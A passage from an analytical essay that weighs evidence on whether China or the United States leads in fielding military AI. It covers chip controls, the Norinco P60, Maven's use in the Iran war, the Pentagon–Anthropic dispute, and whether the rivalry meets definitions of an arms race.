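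The controls probably slow the PLA less than they slow Chinese AI companies. A military laboratory that needs eight chips can usually buy them from smugglers, but a company that needs a hundred thousand would find them harder to hide. Bresnick concedes that several military uses, particularly recognizing objects in images, don't need advanced chips. The controls are therefore likely to affect the PLA mainly indirectly, by delaying or weakening Chinese models. He calls them a delaying tactic that gives the Pentagon more time.

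### Demand for foreign chips as evidence of commitment

Getting a restricted chip takes money, time and often a shell company, so these purchases are good evidence that military researchers badly want AI. They are weaker evidence that Xi does, because laboratory directors and middlemen go to most of the trouble. Like researchers everywhere, a director might want H100s because they are fast and most AI software runs well on them.

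The purchases also suggest a limit to what orders from the top can achieve. Beijing has pressed for domestic technology for years, but Mulvenon told senators that the PLA keeps designing American technology into its systems. Reuters looked at two years of patent applications from the PLA's defence technology university and the Seven Sons, and found 35 that cited the A100 and 15 that cited Huawei's Ascend chips. WireScreen found that units often asked for Nvidia chips inside servers from approved Chinese brands, which would look like domestic purchases on paper. The units may not have been hiding anything, since those brands have long sold servers with Nvidia chips. If the Central Military Commission's own purchasing offices are buying American chips, some of this buying is probably tolerated policy rather than disobedience.

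Beijing's handling of the H200 is better evidence of what the leaders themselves want. Washington reopened sales in December 2025, but in June 2026 the Chinese authorities were still blocking the country's AI companies from buying the chip, partly to protect domestic chipmakers. They accepted slower AI development for the sake of a chip industry that Washington can't cut off. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the leadership wants the most capable AI as fast as possible, although a government preparing for a long war might well make the same choice.

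## Comparing what each military has built and uses

Good chips and models give an army an advantage only once its units have systems that work. According to the results statement, China's units have such systems, and one part of the comparison statement is that China is further along than the United States in fielding them. Both claims are hard to judge from news stories, because a "DeepSeek-powered" military vehicle could be anything from a product in a brochure to a brigade's standard equipment.

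### Eight stages from research paper to war

It helps to ask which stage a system has reached and what evidence would prove it.

| Stage | Evidence that proves it | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Research paper | A published method with results | Whether it works outside the laboratory |
| Tender | A dated notice from a military buyer | Whether anyone delivered the product |
| Prototype | Footage or measurements of a working example | How it performs when the maker doesn't choose the conditions |
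| Public display | The object itself, at a fair or in a parade | Whether the software works, or is there at all |
| Unit trial | An identifiable ordinary unit operating it | Whether the unit kept it |
| Large exercise | Several units using it against an opponent who interferes | How it would do in a real fight |
| Routine issue | Deliveries to many units, with training and spare parts | How often they use it, and for what |
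| Use in war | Records or reports that tie it to particular operations | Whether it helped |

Systems don't always go through the stages in this order. An army at war may send a prototype straight to the front, and a company may display a vehicle before its software works. A system provides little evidence for the results statement unless it has reached at least the sixth stage.

A machine and its software can also be at different stages. The Rocket Force flies the TB-001 drone on reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan, so the aircraft is in ordinary use. But a person may be flying it remotely the whole time, so the flights are not evidence that it has AI on board.

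Combining evidence from different stages of development can make it seem that a military has a system nobody has seen. Reuters found a PLA tender from November 2024 for AI-powered robot dogs that would scout together and clear explosives, but couldn't tell whether anyone had filled it, so those robots may not exist. State media have also released images of armed robot dogs in military drills, but soldiers may have been steering them. Together, the tender and the images don't establish that the PLA already has packs of autonomous robot dogs.

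### Chinese systems on the scale

The parade in Beijing on 3 September 2025 included drones, large unmanned submarines and unmanned ground vehicles, many carried on trucks. Two weeks earlier, a Chinese military official had told reporters that all the weapons to be shown were in active service. If he was right, they had reached routine issue, but he gave no numbers or unit names, and armies have an obvious reason to make this claim before a parade. The parade itself proves only that China displayed the weapons publicly. It is especially weak evidence about AI, because a drone on a truck looks the same whether it can choose its own route or needs a pilot.

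The Pentagon's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025), which covers 2024, found that the unmanned systems China advertised that year still mostly depended on people. This is a reason to be cautious about the parade, but it doesn't settle the matter, because AI can change a lot in a year.

The 200-drone swarm that state television showed in January 2026 belongs at the prototype stage. Researchers from a military university ran the test, and the broadcast showed no ordinary unit taking part. It isn't clear whether the drones coped with jamming or how much of the flight the researchers had planned in advance. Reuters also saw about two dozen tenders and patents for drones that recognize and track targets or fly in formation with little human help. These documents are evidence for the first two stages.

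The war in Ukraine suggests that going from such tests to combat is a large step. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Carnegie Endowment), Steckler (2026) points out that Russia and Ukraine each produce millions of unmanned systems a year, and that most are limited by their pilots' skill. Some units in Ukraine connect drones to their pilots with fibre-optic cable, which the enemy can't jam. Both armies have very strong reasons to want autonomous drones, so the difficulty is probably technical rather than a lack of commitment.

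Decision-support tools are harder to assign to a stage. The Pentagon reports that in 2024 the PLA was still working out its theory and doctrine for intelligentized warfare and kept experimenting with AI. It also reports that AI and unmanned systems increasingly appear in PLA exercises and training. This sounds like the sixth stage, but the Pentagon doesn't name a tool, a unit or an exercise, and its statement could be true even if the exercises only used drones to drop practice bombs.

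The report also judges that the PLA is almost certainly working to add more AI to its war games, in which staff would compare the likely results of several plans before the commander chose one. Wang and colleagues at RAND found concepts for faster combat decisions in PLA writing but no concrete applications. The procurement notices show that units want such software. Some units have probably tried it, and a theatre headquarters could be using it every day on a closed network without outsiders noticing.

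The strongest official claim that China has fielded military AI concerns satellites. China had more than 359 satellites for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance in January 2024, over three times as many as in 2018, and the Pentagon describes the PLA as "investing in and fielding" automated detection and tracking from low orbit. That phrase covers several technologies, so it is unclear which ones the PLA already has and which it is still developing. Still, automated detection and tracking is probably the kind of Chinese military AI closest to routine use, because recognizing objects in images is one of the older uses of AI and that many satellites must produce far more images than analysts can look at.

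Footage from manufacturers is usually weaker evidence. The state-owned arms maker Norinco displayed its VU-T10, an armoured unmanned ground vehicle, at the 2024 Zhuhai air show and later released video of it firing its cannon in a trial. Mandal reports in *China's Norinco conducts VU-T10 UGV trials* that the company gave no details of the results. The video is decent evidence of a working prototype, but it doesn't show whether a person or software aimed the gun.

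### The Norinco P60

Another Norinco vehicle, the P60, has become one of the most quoted examples of Chinese military AI. The main events, mostly as Asia Times reported them, were these:

- October 2024: IDriverPlus, a self-driving company, agreed with a Norinco subsidiary to develop unmanned all-terrain rescue vehicles.
- 20 January 2025: DeepSeek released its R1 model.
- 17 to 21 February: Norinco showed a small six-wheeled vehicle at an arms fair in Abu Dhabi, under the name CS/VP16B.
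- 27 February: Landship, a company from the same founders as IDriverPlus, announced that it had put DeepSeek into this vehicle, which it called the Xingji P60.
- 27 October: a Reuters story by Baptista and Potkin (2025), *Robot dogs and AI drone swarms*, opened with the P60 and stated that DeepSeek powered it.

The vehicle certainly exists. Army Recognition's *China expands its Lynx family with the new CS/VP16B* describes the vehicle in Abu Dhabi as an updated version of an existing model. It weighed 2.4 tonnes and could carry a tonne of supplies or two wounded soldiers. It could drive itself at 50 kilometres per hour, or a person could control it from up to 2 kilometres away. The article doesn't mention DeepSeek.

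Norinco had also shown versions of the CS/VP16B in an earlier video. Cranny-Evans reports in *China displays family of unmanned Lynx high-mobility vehicles* that two people in PLA uniforms in it together operated a single vehicle with hand-held controllers. The uniforms suggest some contact with the PLA, but a company can arrange that for a film. The video also shows that Norinco had unmanned versions before DeepSeek became famous, so the language model can hardly be what made the vehicle unmanned.

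Landship said that the P60 combined its civilian self-driving software with DeepSeek. The self-driving software presumably does the steering. A language model could help interpret spoken orders or summarize reports, but it would be a strange choice for avoiding obstacles at 50 kilometres per hour. Reuters mentioned the speed and DeepSeek together in its opening lines, so readers could easily assume that DeepSeek explains the speed.

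The timing also raises doubt about whether the P60 was running DeepSeek in Abu Dhabi, since the fair opened only 28 days after R1's release. Asia Times reports that a Landship white paper set a goal of putting R1 on Huawei's computer for self-driving vehicles in March, after the fair had closed. If the P60 relied on that computer, it may not have been running DeepSeek at the fair, though Landship could have used other hardware or an older DeepSeek model. The full R1 is far too big for a small vehicle's computer, so a distilled version is more likely.

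Most of the people who promoted the P60 had something to gain. Landship wrote the white paper to promote military uses of DeepSeek, with help from Huawei, whose chips would run the model. According to Reuters, Communist Party officials praised the vehicle in press statements as an early sign of how Beijing was using AI to catch up with the United States. Reuters asked Norinco, DeepSeek and the defence ministry about their military use of AI and got no reply.

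The evidence shows only that the P60 has been publicly displayed. The claim that it uses DeepSeek comes from a supplier's announcement, which doesn't clearly prove that even a working prototype exists. Companies also use arms fairs abroad to find foreign customers, so the vehicle's appearance on Norinco's stand is weak evidence that the PLA wanted it. A contract award notice would be stronger evidence, and photographs of several P60s in an ordinary brigade would be much stronger still.

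Later accounts claimed more without adding evidence. Army Recognition's *Chinese army adopts DeepSeek to integrate AI into battlefield operations* credits Reuters with documenting "early field uses" and describes a move from laboratory demonstrations to deployment, but Reuters had written that it couldn't establish whether all the products had been built. PLA units quite possibly use DeepSeek in the field, but the P60 doesn't show that they do.

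### American systems on the scale

American forces used the Maven Smart System to speed up targeting in the war with Iran, as Steckler describes. Maven has relied mainly on computer vision, software that recognizes objects in images. More recently it gained language models, including Anthropic's Claude.

According to press reports that Steckler cites, Claude was also used in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. It is unclear whether it helped plan the operation or only summarized documents. A careful analyst would want to know which, just as they would want details if Chinese media reported that DeepSeek had "played a role" in a PLA raid.

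Replicator was much less successful. The Pentagon launched the programme in August 2023 and promised to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, partly to offset China's larger numbers of drones. According to press reports, only hundreds had been delivered by that deadline, and in October 2025 Reuters still described fielding thousands by the end of the year as an aim. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group then took over the work, and Congress seems willing to give it only a small part of what it asked for. It is also unclear how many of the delivered drones can do much without a pilot, because Steckler finds that drone autonomy still requires significant human involvement.

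AI is clearly routine in US military office work. Even by the lower of the two official counts, the chatbot platform GenAI.mil had reached 1.2 million people by May 2026, in a department of about three million. Officials would struggle to invent a platform that so many employees can check for themselves. PLA units have bought systems based on DeepSeek, but nobody has published how many people use them.

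### What the targeting figures from Iran mean

The most impressive American figures come from an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery for the armed forces. According to Steckler, the official said computer vision raised the number of targets staff could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and adding Claude raised it to 5,000. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war.

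That is an average of about 340 strikes a day, or 7% of the claimed capacity. At 5,000 a day, staff could have processed the whole list in under three days, so for most of the campaign something else must have limited the number of strikes, such as the supply of aircraft and bombs, human checks, or the number of targets worth hitting. At the old rate of fewer than 100 a day, the same list would have taken more than four months. If the figures are right, raising capacity to 1,000 a day could have greatly increased the total number of strikes, but raising it further to 5,000 probably added few. The second increase may still have helped with moving targets, where an hour's delay can be decisive.

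Even this is uncertain because the official didn't define "processing", which could mean anything from spotting a vehicle to preparing a complete strike. Planners may also have chosen many of the targets before the war, and the first days were probably much busier than the daily average.

Wartime use proves that officers relied on the software under pressure, that it ran on real data, and that someone had solved enough of the practical problems to connect it to the people who give orders. Many promising systems never get that far. The United States also gained records of how its software performed against a real enemy, the sort of data PLA engineers say they lack.

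But none of this shows that the software's targets were good ones, because a count of targets doesn't show how many were wrong. The scale of the bombing doesn't show what AI contributed either, since American aircraft flew hundreds of thousands of attack sorties in Vietnam without it. Steckler makes this comparison himself and concludes that faster targeting in Iran brought neither strategic success nor a new way of fighting. That seems fair, although whether bombing the targets was a good plan doesn't depend on the software that found them.

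The war with Iran is also weak evidence of how a system like Maven would perform against China. The PLA plans to attack the satellites, data links and headquarters that Maven depends on, and is far better equipped to do so than Iran. Such a system could therefore fail in the first hours of a war over Taiwan even if it worked well against Iran.

The PLA has not fought a recent war in which it could have used AI systems, so their absence from combat is very weak evidence about the quality of Chinese software. A fairer test would compare how both militaries' systems perform in large exercises against opponents who jam and deceive them, but neither country publishes enough about such exercises.

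### Is the American effort top-down?

The January 2026 strategy is the most ambitious American order on military AI and the counterpart of Xi's speeches. It calls for an "AI-first" force "across all components, from front to back", and states that this takes more than adding AI to existing ways of working. It is more specific than anything Xi has published, because it names flagship projects. The strategy is good evidence of what Hegseth wants, but Maven, the most successful American example of military AI, owes little to it. Maven was almost nine years old by then and had grown under several defence secretaries.

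Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, examines the barriers to putting that order into practice among the troops. He uses autonomous drones as a test case and draws on interviews with people in the Pentagon, the defence industry, universities and the Ukrainian armed forces. He sorts the barriers into eight kinds: technology, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration and oversight.

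Any military would face some of the technical barriers. A drone can carry limited weight and has limited power, and the best object-detection models that fit on small devices perform about 30% worse than their laboratory versions. To navigate without GPS, a drone needs several kinds of sensor, each of which adds weight. The self-driving car company Waymo still uses remote staff to help its cars out of difficulty, even though the cars are large, stay on approved roads and operate where nobody is trying to fool them.

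The organisational barriers are more specific to the Pentagon. One of Steckler's examples is the Army's fitness test. The Army began developing a replacement in 2013, tried out a six-event version in 2017, made it official in 2022 and replaced it in June 2025. He argues that if changing a fitness test takes twelve years, changing how the military fights will take longer. The analogy isn't perfect, because nobody thought the outcome of a war depended on the fitness test. He accepts that a war for survival would remove most of the barriers, but by then it might be too late to redesign units, training and factories.

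The PLA has an equivalent problem because it issues its doctrine in whole generations. It released the main document of the current generation in November 2020, 21 years after the previous generation. According to the Pentagon, PLA leaders complain that this system doesn't let them update doctrine as they learn. Officers who want to change how brigades fight with AI may have to wait for new doctrine, whatever Xi says. China is in a much better position industrially, though. Steckler writes that the United States would need substitutes for Chinese drone parts, and that such substitutes don't exist yet.

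He would keep some of the barriers, including testing and human accountability. These slow adoption, but soldiers are unlikely to use a system they don't trust, so cutting the tests could leave the Pentagon with more software that soldiers use less. Adoption speed is therefore an incomplete measure of commitment, because the military that adopts AI faster won't necessarily rely on it more in combat.

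### The dispute with Anthropic

Hegseth's dispute with Anthropic tested whether the American system follows orders about AI. The company had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Its terms barred using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth wanted no such restrictions, and in January 2026 he told the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree, and the company refused the day before, according to Bot Mutiny's account of the court record in *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

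President Trump then told government agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026) reported that Hegseth went further, ordering Pentagon contractors and their partners to stop all business with Anthropic. If the order were taken literally, an aircraft maker could have lost its Pentagon work for using Claude to write advertisements. In March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and on 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered its products removed within 180 days.

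In late March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the ban. The administration then removed the risk labels at issue in her case and allowed government staff and contractors to keep using Claude, according to China Daily's *Court rebuffs Anthropic in AI battle with Pentagon* (2026). In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation under the other law. As a result, according to MeriTalk, contractors couldn't use Claude for Pentagon work but could use it elsewhere.

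The final rulings were split in roughly the same way. On 27 August Lin struck down one designation as unlawful but agreed that the Pentagon could choose its own suppliers. She also blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. On 25 September the appeals court upheld the other designation 2–1. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic was considering asking the full court to review the decision.

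The judges disagreed about the Pentagon's motives as well as the law. The appeals court found it reasonable to fear that an overly constrained model might shut down during an operation. Lin found that the administration had punished Anthropic for its views. She noted that the Pentagon kept seeking work with the company after calling it a risk (Weinger, 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*). Anthropic says AI isn't yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons.

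Air Force Times reported that some users in the armed forces were stalling on removing Claude, while others were preparing to return to it once the dispute ended. One IT contractor complained that the order came just when operators had "finally gotten" comfortable with AI. These accounts are partly anonymous and come from people who liked the product, but they should still count against American execution. Many analysts would treat a similar article about PLA units keeping a forbidden American model as proof that Xi's orders don't reach the ranks.

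The resistance also suggests that ordinary staff found the tool useful, which supports the American side on results. Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance* notes that Claude was being used in the Iran conflict while the Pentagon was supposed to be phasing it out. This shows that the technology had spread widely and that the phase-out order had changed little by then.

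During a war, Hegseth gave up a model that many of his own staff considered the best available, to avoid depending on a company that set limits on its use. Beijing similarly kept Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's H200. Both decisions bear on the commitment claim because leaders who call AI vital accepted worse AI for the sake of control. A court could overrule part of Hegseth's decision, but no Chinese court could overrule Xi. This gives Xi more power over contractors, although a mistaken order might also go uncorrected for longer.

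### Who leads?

Some people think the United States is ahead because it has better models and has used military AI in combat. Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told Congress that American forces excel at getting technology into use. Maven is evidence of this in targeting, and GenAI.mil is evidence of it in office work. Part of the apparent lead comes from America having been at war and from how much its officials, contractors and courts reveal. The lead in models may also matter less than it seems. Steckler cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that states gain military advantage from spreading a technology through their forces, not just from inventing it.

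Others put China ahead because it makes more drones and buys civilian technology quickly. China does have a manufacturing advantage, and American dependence on Chinese parts makes it a bigger problem for the Pentagon. But the capacity to make millions of remote-controlled drones doesn't automatically give the PLA autonomous ones. The case for quick buying rests mostly on small requests with short deadlines. These show that PLA units can request things quickly, but there is little evidence that the units received and kept what they requested.

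Comparing systems with similar tasks is more useful than ranking the two militaries overall. A single ranking would be meaningless, since one country may lead in targeting software and the other in cheap drones. CSET's work on the PLA's obstacles leans toward the more cautious view that nobody can compare the two. That is right about a single ranking, but applying it too strictly would mean ignoring good evidence.

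| Task | System | Highest stage supported | Main evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding objects in imagery | China: automated detection from satellites | Routine issue, at least in part | One phrase in the Pentagon's report | Low |
| Finding objects in imagery | US: Maven's computer vision | Use in war | Officials' accounts of the Iran campaign | High |
| Helping commanders decide | China: decision-support tools | Tender, with unit trials likely | Procurement notices and officers' articles | Low |
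| Helping commanders decide | US: Maven with language models | Use in war | Officials' figures and press reports | High for use, low for its effect |
| Controlling groups of drones | China: the 200-drone swarm | Prototype | State television | Moderate |
| Controlling groups of drones | US: Replicator and its successor | Routine issue in small numbers | Press reports of deliveries | Moderate for the drones, low for their autonomy |
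| Language models for staff | China: DeepSeek-based systems | Contracts awarded, use likely | Procurement notices | Moderate |
| Language models for staff | US: GenAI.mil | Routine issue | Two officials' user counts | High |

The American system is at a later stage in three of the four pairs and level or slightly ahead in the other, depending on how autonomous Replicator's drones are. The comparison is least certain for the first two pairs, because software on a closed Chinese network would leave few traces. It is more certain for the last pair, because if more than a million people in the PLA were using a chatbot at work, some of them would probably have mentioned it in PLA Daily, which often covers AI. The balance in drones could change quickly if China put the software from its swarm tests into machines its factories can already make.

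## Testing whether the two sides are in an arms race

Asking which military leads assumes that the two are racing each other. They might instead be adopting AI at the same time for separate reasons, as banks and hospitals are. The difference matters because one side's restraint could slow the other only if the other is reacting to it.

### What counts as an arms race

An arms race is a competition in which each side builds up its forces in response to the other. The political scientist Michael Wallace proposed a stricter definition in 1979, and *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) applies it to AI. Wallace's definition requires abnormally fast growth in military spending by two or more countries at once, caused by their rivalry and not by unrelated domestic forces. The countries must also have roughly comparable capabilities and closely linked foreign and defence policies.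 Wallace considered growth of 4% to 5% a year after inflation normal, whereas growth in an arms race exceeds 10% and may reach 20% to 25%. Other scholars set different thresholds or none, but most look for unusually rapid growth.

By this definition, an army that replaces its old radios with a particular enemy in mind is in an arms race only if it buys more radios, or buys them sooner, than it would have without that enemy. Nobody can observe what the army would have bought without the enemy, so the cause of a build-up is much harder to establish than its speed.

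### Does military AI pass?

In 2021 Scharre argued that military spending on AI was too low to count as an arms race. Bloomberg Government had found about $5 billion for AI research and development in the Pentagon's fiscal 2020 budget, roughly 0.7% of the total. He also argued that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile, and that most private investment in it has nothing to do with weapons. *AI and Arms Races*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, similarly argues that profit drives the competition and that the leading companies aren't building weapons.

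The case that military AI now meets the test for an arms race rests mainly on growth in contracts. The US government's monthly contract obligations for AI have risen at least sixfold since the early 2020s. The stated value of the PLA's published AI contracts rose by 12.5% between the last eight months of 2023 and the same months of 2024, also above Wallace's 10% threshold. The leading companies have also moved closer to the military. On 1 May 2026 the Department of War announced that eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, had agreed to run their most advanced AI on its classified networks, according to Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026).

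But Wallace was writing about whole military budgets. Spending on any new technology starts near zero, so almost every new technology would meet his threshold for an arms race. Suppose AI spending is 0.7% of a budget and grows by 25% a year, while everything else grows by 4%. The whole budget then grows by about 4.1%, which is normal.

Total defence budgets don't clearly meet the test either. China's official defence budget grew by about 7% a year from 2023 to 2025, between Wallace's normal rate and his arms-race rate. The Trump administration's request of $1.5 trillion for fiscal 2027 would have increased the US budget by far more than 10%, but Congress seems likely to approve something closer to $1 trillion.

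The Anglo-German naval race before 1914, one of Scharre's own examples, was mostly about battleships, so someone who thinks there is an AI race could reasonably argue for using a narrow measure. But battleships were expensive enough to strain national budgets, and each navy could count the other's. Counting is much less useful for AI. A Chinese state conglomerate flew swarms of 67, 119 and then 200 drones by May 2018, and the swarm on state television in January 2026 had just over 200. The software may have improved enormously in between, but we couldn't tell from the number of drones.

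Scharre still seems right about total spending. American spending on military AI has probably grown at the pace of an arms race, but the evidence for China is one comparison between two short periods.

### Who has reacted to whom

The record of action and reaction goes back at least to 2014, when the Pentagon launched the Third Offset Strategy, a plan to regain its military edge through learning systems, cooperation between people and machines, and autonomous weapons. Elsa Kania, an analyst of Chinese military technology, describes it in an essay for the Hoover Institution as a reaction to China and Russia, whose better networks and long-range weapons threatened American forces near them. PLA strategists then studied the plan closely, and Kania thinks it intensified their own search for new technology.

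She finds two other triggers for China's national AI plan of July 2017. In the spring of 2016 AlphaGo, a Google company's program, beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go. The PLA's Joint Staff Department later cited the match as proof of what AI could do for command. Around the same time the US government began working towards a national AI strategy, which seems to have made the Chinese government more worried about falling behind.

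Kania's account is plausible, but it also contains evidence of causes other than the military rivalry. One was AlphaGo, a board-game program built by a company rather than the US military. The Chinese state had also been funding early AI research since the late 1980s, and Beijing had economic reasons for its 2017 plan. The PLA would almost certainly have adopted AI without the Third Offset, though perhaps later.

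The later moves are similarly mixed:

| Move | Evidence that it was a response | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|
| American AI Initiative, February 2019 | Kania finds that worry about China, including its 2017 plan, influenced calls for a strategy | Many other countries were launching AI strategies |
| US chip controls, October 2022 | They target China and cite its military AI | Few |
| Replicator, August 2023 | The Pentagon wanted to offset China's larger numbers of drones | Cheap drones had proved useful in Ukraine |
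| Chinese planning recommendations, October 2025 | They include ways to counter intelligent forces, which implies an enemy that has them | They repeat a formula from 2020 |
| US "AI-first" strategy, January 2026 | Hegseth calls military AI a race | Commercial models had become much better |

The US chip controls are the clearest response by one side to the other, because they would make little sense if China were not a rival. But they don't fit the definition of an arms race very well, because they slow China's build-up without adding to American forces.

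Whether a document names the rival is a poor guide to whether the rival prompted it. President Trump's order launching the American AI Initiative didn't mention China, though China was clearly on its supporters' minds. In 2021 a commission that Congress had set up to study AI and security said explicitly that it took seriously China's ambition to lead the world in AI within a decade, which is the goal of the 2017 plan. The commission's reports are good evidence that the Chinese plan affected the American debate, but they don't show how much less the Pentagon would have spent without the plan.

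Politicians also invoke China to win arguments at home. Senator Ted Cruz, quoted by the legal affairs site Lawfare, said when he announced a hearing in May 2025 that the way to beat China was to outrace it in innovation. He was arguing for light regulation of American companies, which he might well have favoured even if China had no AI. Hegseth's claim that "speed wins" is more relevant, because he used it to justify orders to the armed forces. He also told them to accept that moving too slowly was riskier than using imperfectly aligned AI.

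The Pentagon's agreements with the eight companies show how a move with a domestic cause can look like racing. Hegseth had broken with Anthropic two months earlier, and his department said using many suppliers would keep it from depending on one. China may still have been a motive, but the dispute gave the Pentagon enough reason to sign up other companies quickly.

In a few cases, an official or someone close to one says outright that a move is a response to the other side. In March 2026, a reporter asked China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs about American plans to use AI to search Chinese power grids and other networks for weaknesses. The question, reproduced in the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks* (2026), quoted a person familiar with the Pentagon's stance as calling the plans "a response to what's coming out of China". That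 explanation may be sincere, but it could also be a way to justify plans the Pentagon wanted anyway, since armed forces have looked for weaknesses in enemy infrastructure ever since they have had bombers.

A better test would use countries that don't regard each other as rivals. If France and Japan increased military AI spending as fast as the United States and China did after 2022, better technology and the war in Ukraine would explain most of the growth. Even this comparison would be imperfect, because France worries about Russia and Japan worries about China.

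### Why beliefs about the other side matter

Scharre thinks "security dilemma" describes the situation better than "arms race". The political scientist Robert Jervis used "security dilemma" to describe how many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Those states may then arm in response, and both sides can end up worse off. Charles Glaser, another political scientist, adds that arming can still be the rational choice in some situations.

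A simple game shows when it is. Suppose Washington and Beijing each decide whether to race or hold back without knowing what the other will do. The numbers are invented and show how much Washington values each outcome:

| | Beijing holds back | Beijing races |
|---|---|---|
| **Washington holds back** | 4 | 0 |
| **Washington races** | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be the probability Washington assigns to Beijing racing. Racing is then worth 2*p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 − *p* to Washington, and holding back is worth 4(1 − *p*) = 4 − 4*p*. Racing is better when 3 − *p* > 4 − 4*p*, or when *p* is above one-third.

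An official who puts the chance of China racing at 20% should hold back, because holding back is worth 3.2 and racing 2.8. If a briefing convinces the official that the chance is 50%, racing becomes the better choice, worth 2.5 against 2, even though nothing has changed in China. If Beijing has the same payoffs and reasons in the same way, it may see Washington's build-up and start racing too. Both then get 2 instead of the 4 they could have had by holding back, and each can point to the other's build-up as proof that it was right to worry.

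If racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, perhaps because a lead in AI would be decisive, then racing is worth 5 − 3*p*, which is higher than 4 − 4*p* whatever *p* is. Washington should then race even if it is certain that Beijing will hold back, and the evidence about Chinese commitment no longer affects the decision.

The threshold also depends on the payoff when both sides race. If that payoff falls from 2 in the original game to 1 because hurried systems cause accidents, the threshold rises from one-third to one-half. If it is below 0, holding back is always better. Two people can therefore agree completely about Xi's intentions and still give opposite advice, because one is much more afraid of what AI might do.

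The strongest form of the commitment claim implies that *p* is close to 1, which makes racing the better choice in both the original game and the one where racing alone yields 5. But if China would build at the same speed whatever America did, it isn't reacting to America, and half of the definition of an arms race isn't met. Anyone who says that Xi's commitment is unconditional and that the two countries are in an arms race has to explain how both can be true. Xi could, for instance, have decided to build whatever happens but adjust the speed to what the Americans do.

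### Which game is it?

Whether the US and China are in an arms race depends mostly on whether a lead would be worth more to each side than mutual restraint. If a lead lasted a long time and had a large effect on the battlefield, racing while the other side held back would be attractive. Faster targeting didn't bring strategic success in Iran, and armies are slow to install new models, so a lead may be worth less than it seems. But it could matter more as AI gets better at improving itself.

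The incentive to race may be strongest when it comes to speed. Robert Work, as deputy defence secretary, asked what America should do if its competitors built "Terminators" that made decisions faster, even if they made bad ones. Scharre fears an "arms race in speed", in which each side hands more decisions to machines just to keep up and neither gains. He compares it to high-frequency trading, where automated trades have contributed to sudden crashes. Regulators can halt trading in a crash, but nobody can halt a war that way. An article in China-US Focus warns that AI-enabled decisions and joint strikes pose the same danger, and that without good communication an isolated incident could escalate quickly.

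He also worries that fear of losing will make armed forces skip tests. His example is the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that can take off like a helicopter. Under pressure to meet its schedule, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem. That problem later caused a crash that killed 19 people. But the programme's manager blamed a funding deadline, not a foreign rival. The case shows that armed forces cut corners even without an arms race, so it can't show how much a race would worsen the problem.

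The game probably differs by type of system. Neither side seems to gain much from letting software launch nuclear weapons on its own, so restraint there may not depend heavily on trust. Software that predicts engine failures is worth having whether or not the rival has it, so buying it isn't racing. Cyber tools are closer to the version of the game in which racing alone has a payoff of 5, because a secret lead is useful and hard for the other side to detect.

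Evidence about the leaders' preferences would also help. If a government rejected verifiable limits that bound both sides equally, that would suggest it values a lead more than mutual restraint. If it rejected limits it couldn't verify, it might only be afraid of being the only side to hold back. Most proposed limits on military AI are hard to verify, because inspectors can count missiles but can't easily check what software a drone runs.

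### The missile gap and the opposite mistake

American officials have badly overestimated a rival before. In August 1958 the intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the "missile gap". By September 1961, using satellite photographs, the agencies had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number seems to have been about four, not counting test pads.

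The mistake was partly to confuse what the Soviet Union could do with what it was doing. The 1958 estimate was largely about what Soviet industry could produce if the leadership wanted it badly enough, and Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the confusion by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. Emil Michael's remark that Beijing "can dictate top down" is also about capacity, and would be true even if Beijing had never dictated anything about military AI.

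After correcting its estimate of Soviet missiles, the United States still went on to deploy more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles of its own, so its beliefs about Soviet numbers can't have been the only reason for the build-up. Kennedy had also made promises, and the Air Force wanted the missiles.

Americans then made the opposite mistake and underestimated the Soviet build-up. In 1965 the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said that the Soviets had given up trying to match American numbers. By about 1970 they had more intercontinental missiles than the United States. More recently, in 2020, the Pentagon put China's stockpile of nuclear warheads in the low 200s and expected it to at least double over the following decade. Two years later the Pentagon put it above 400. Part of that rise may reflect a low starting estimate, since independent analysts already counted more than 300 warheads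 in 2020, but China was clearly building faster than the Pentagon had expected.

History therefore doesn't support always halving or always doubling an alarming estimate. In the original game, a side that races by mistake against a rival that holds back loses 1 point, while a side that holds back by mistake loses 2. That difference is the usual argument for caution, but it covers only one round. If the mistaken race leads the rival to race as well, the side that made the mistake loses 2 points in every later round.

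Satellite photographs settled the missile question, but they can't show what software a headquarters uses.

### How Chinese speakers describe American intentions

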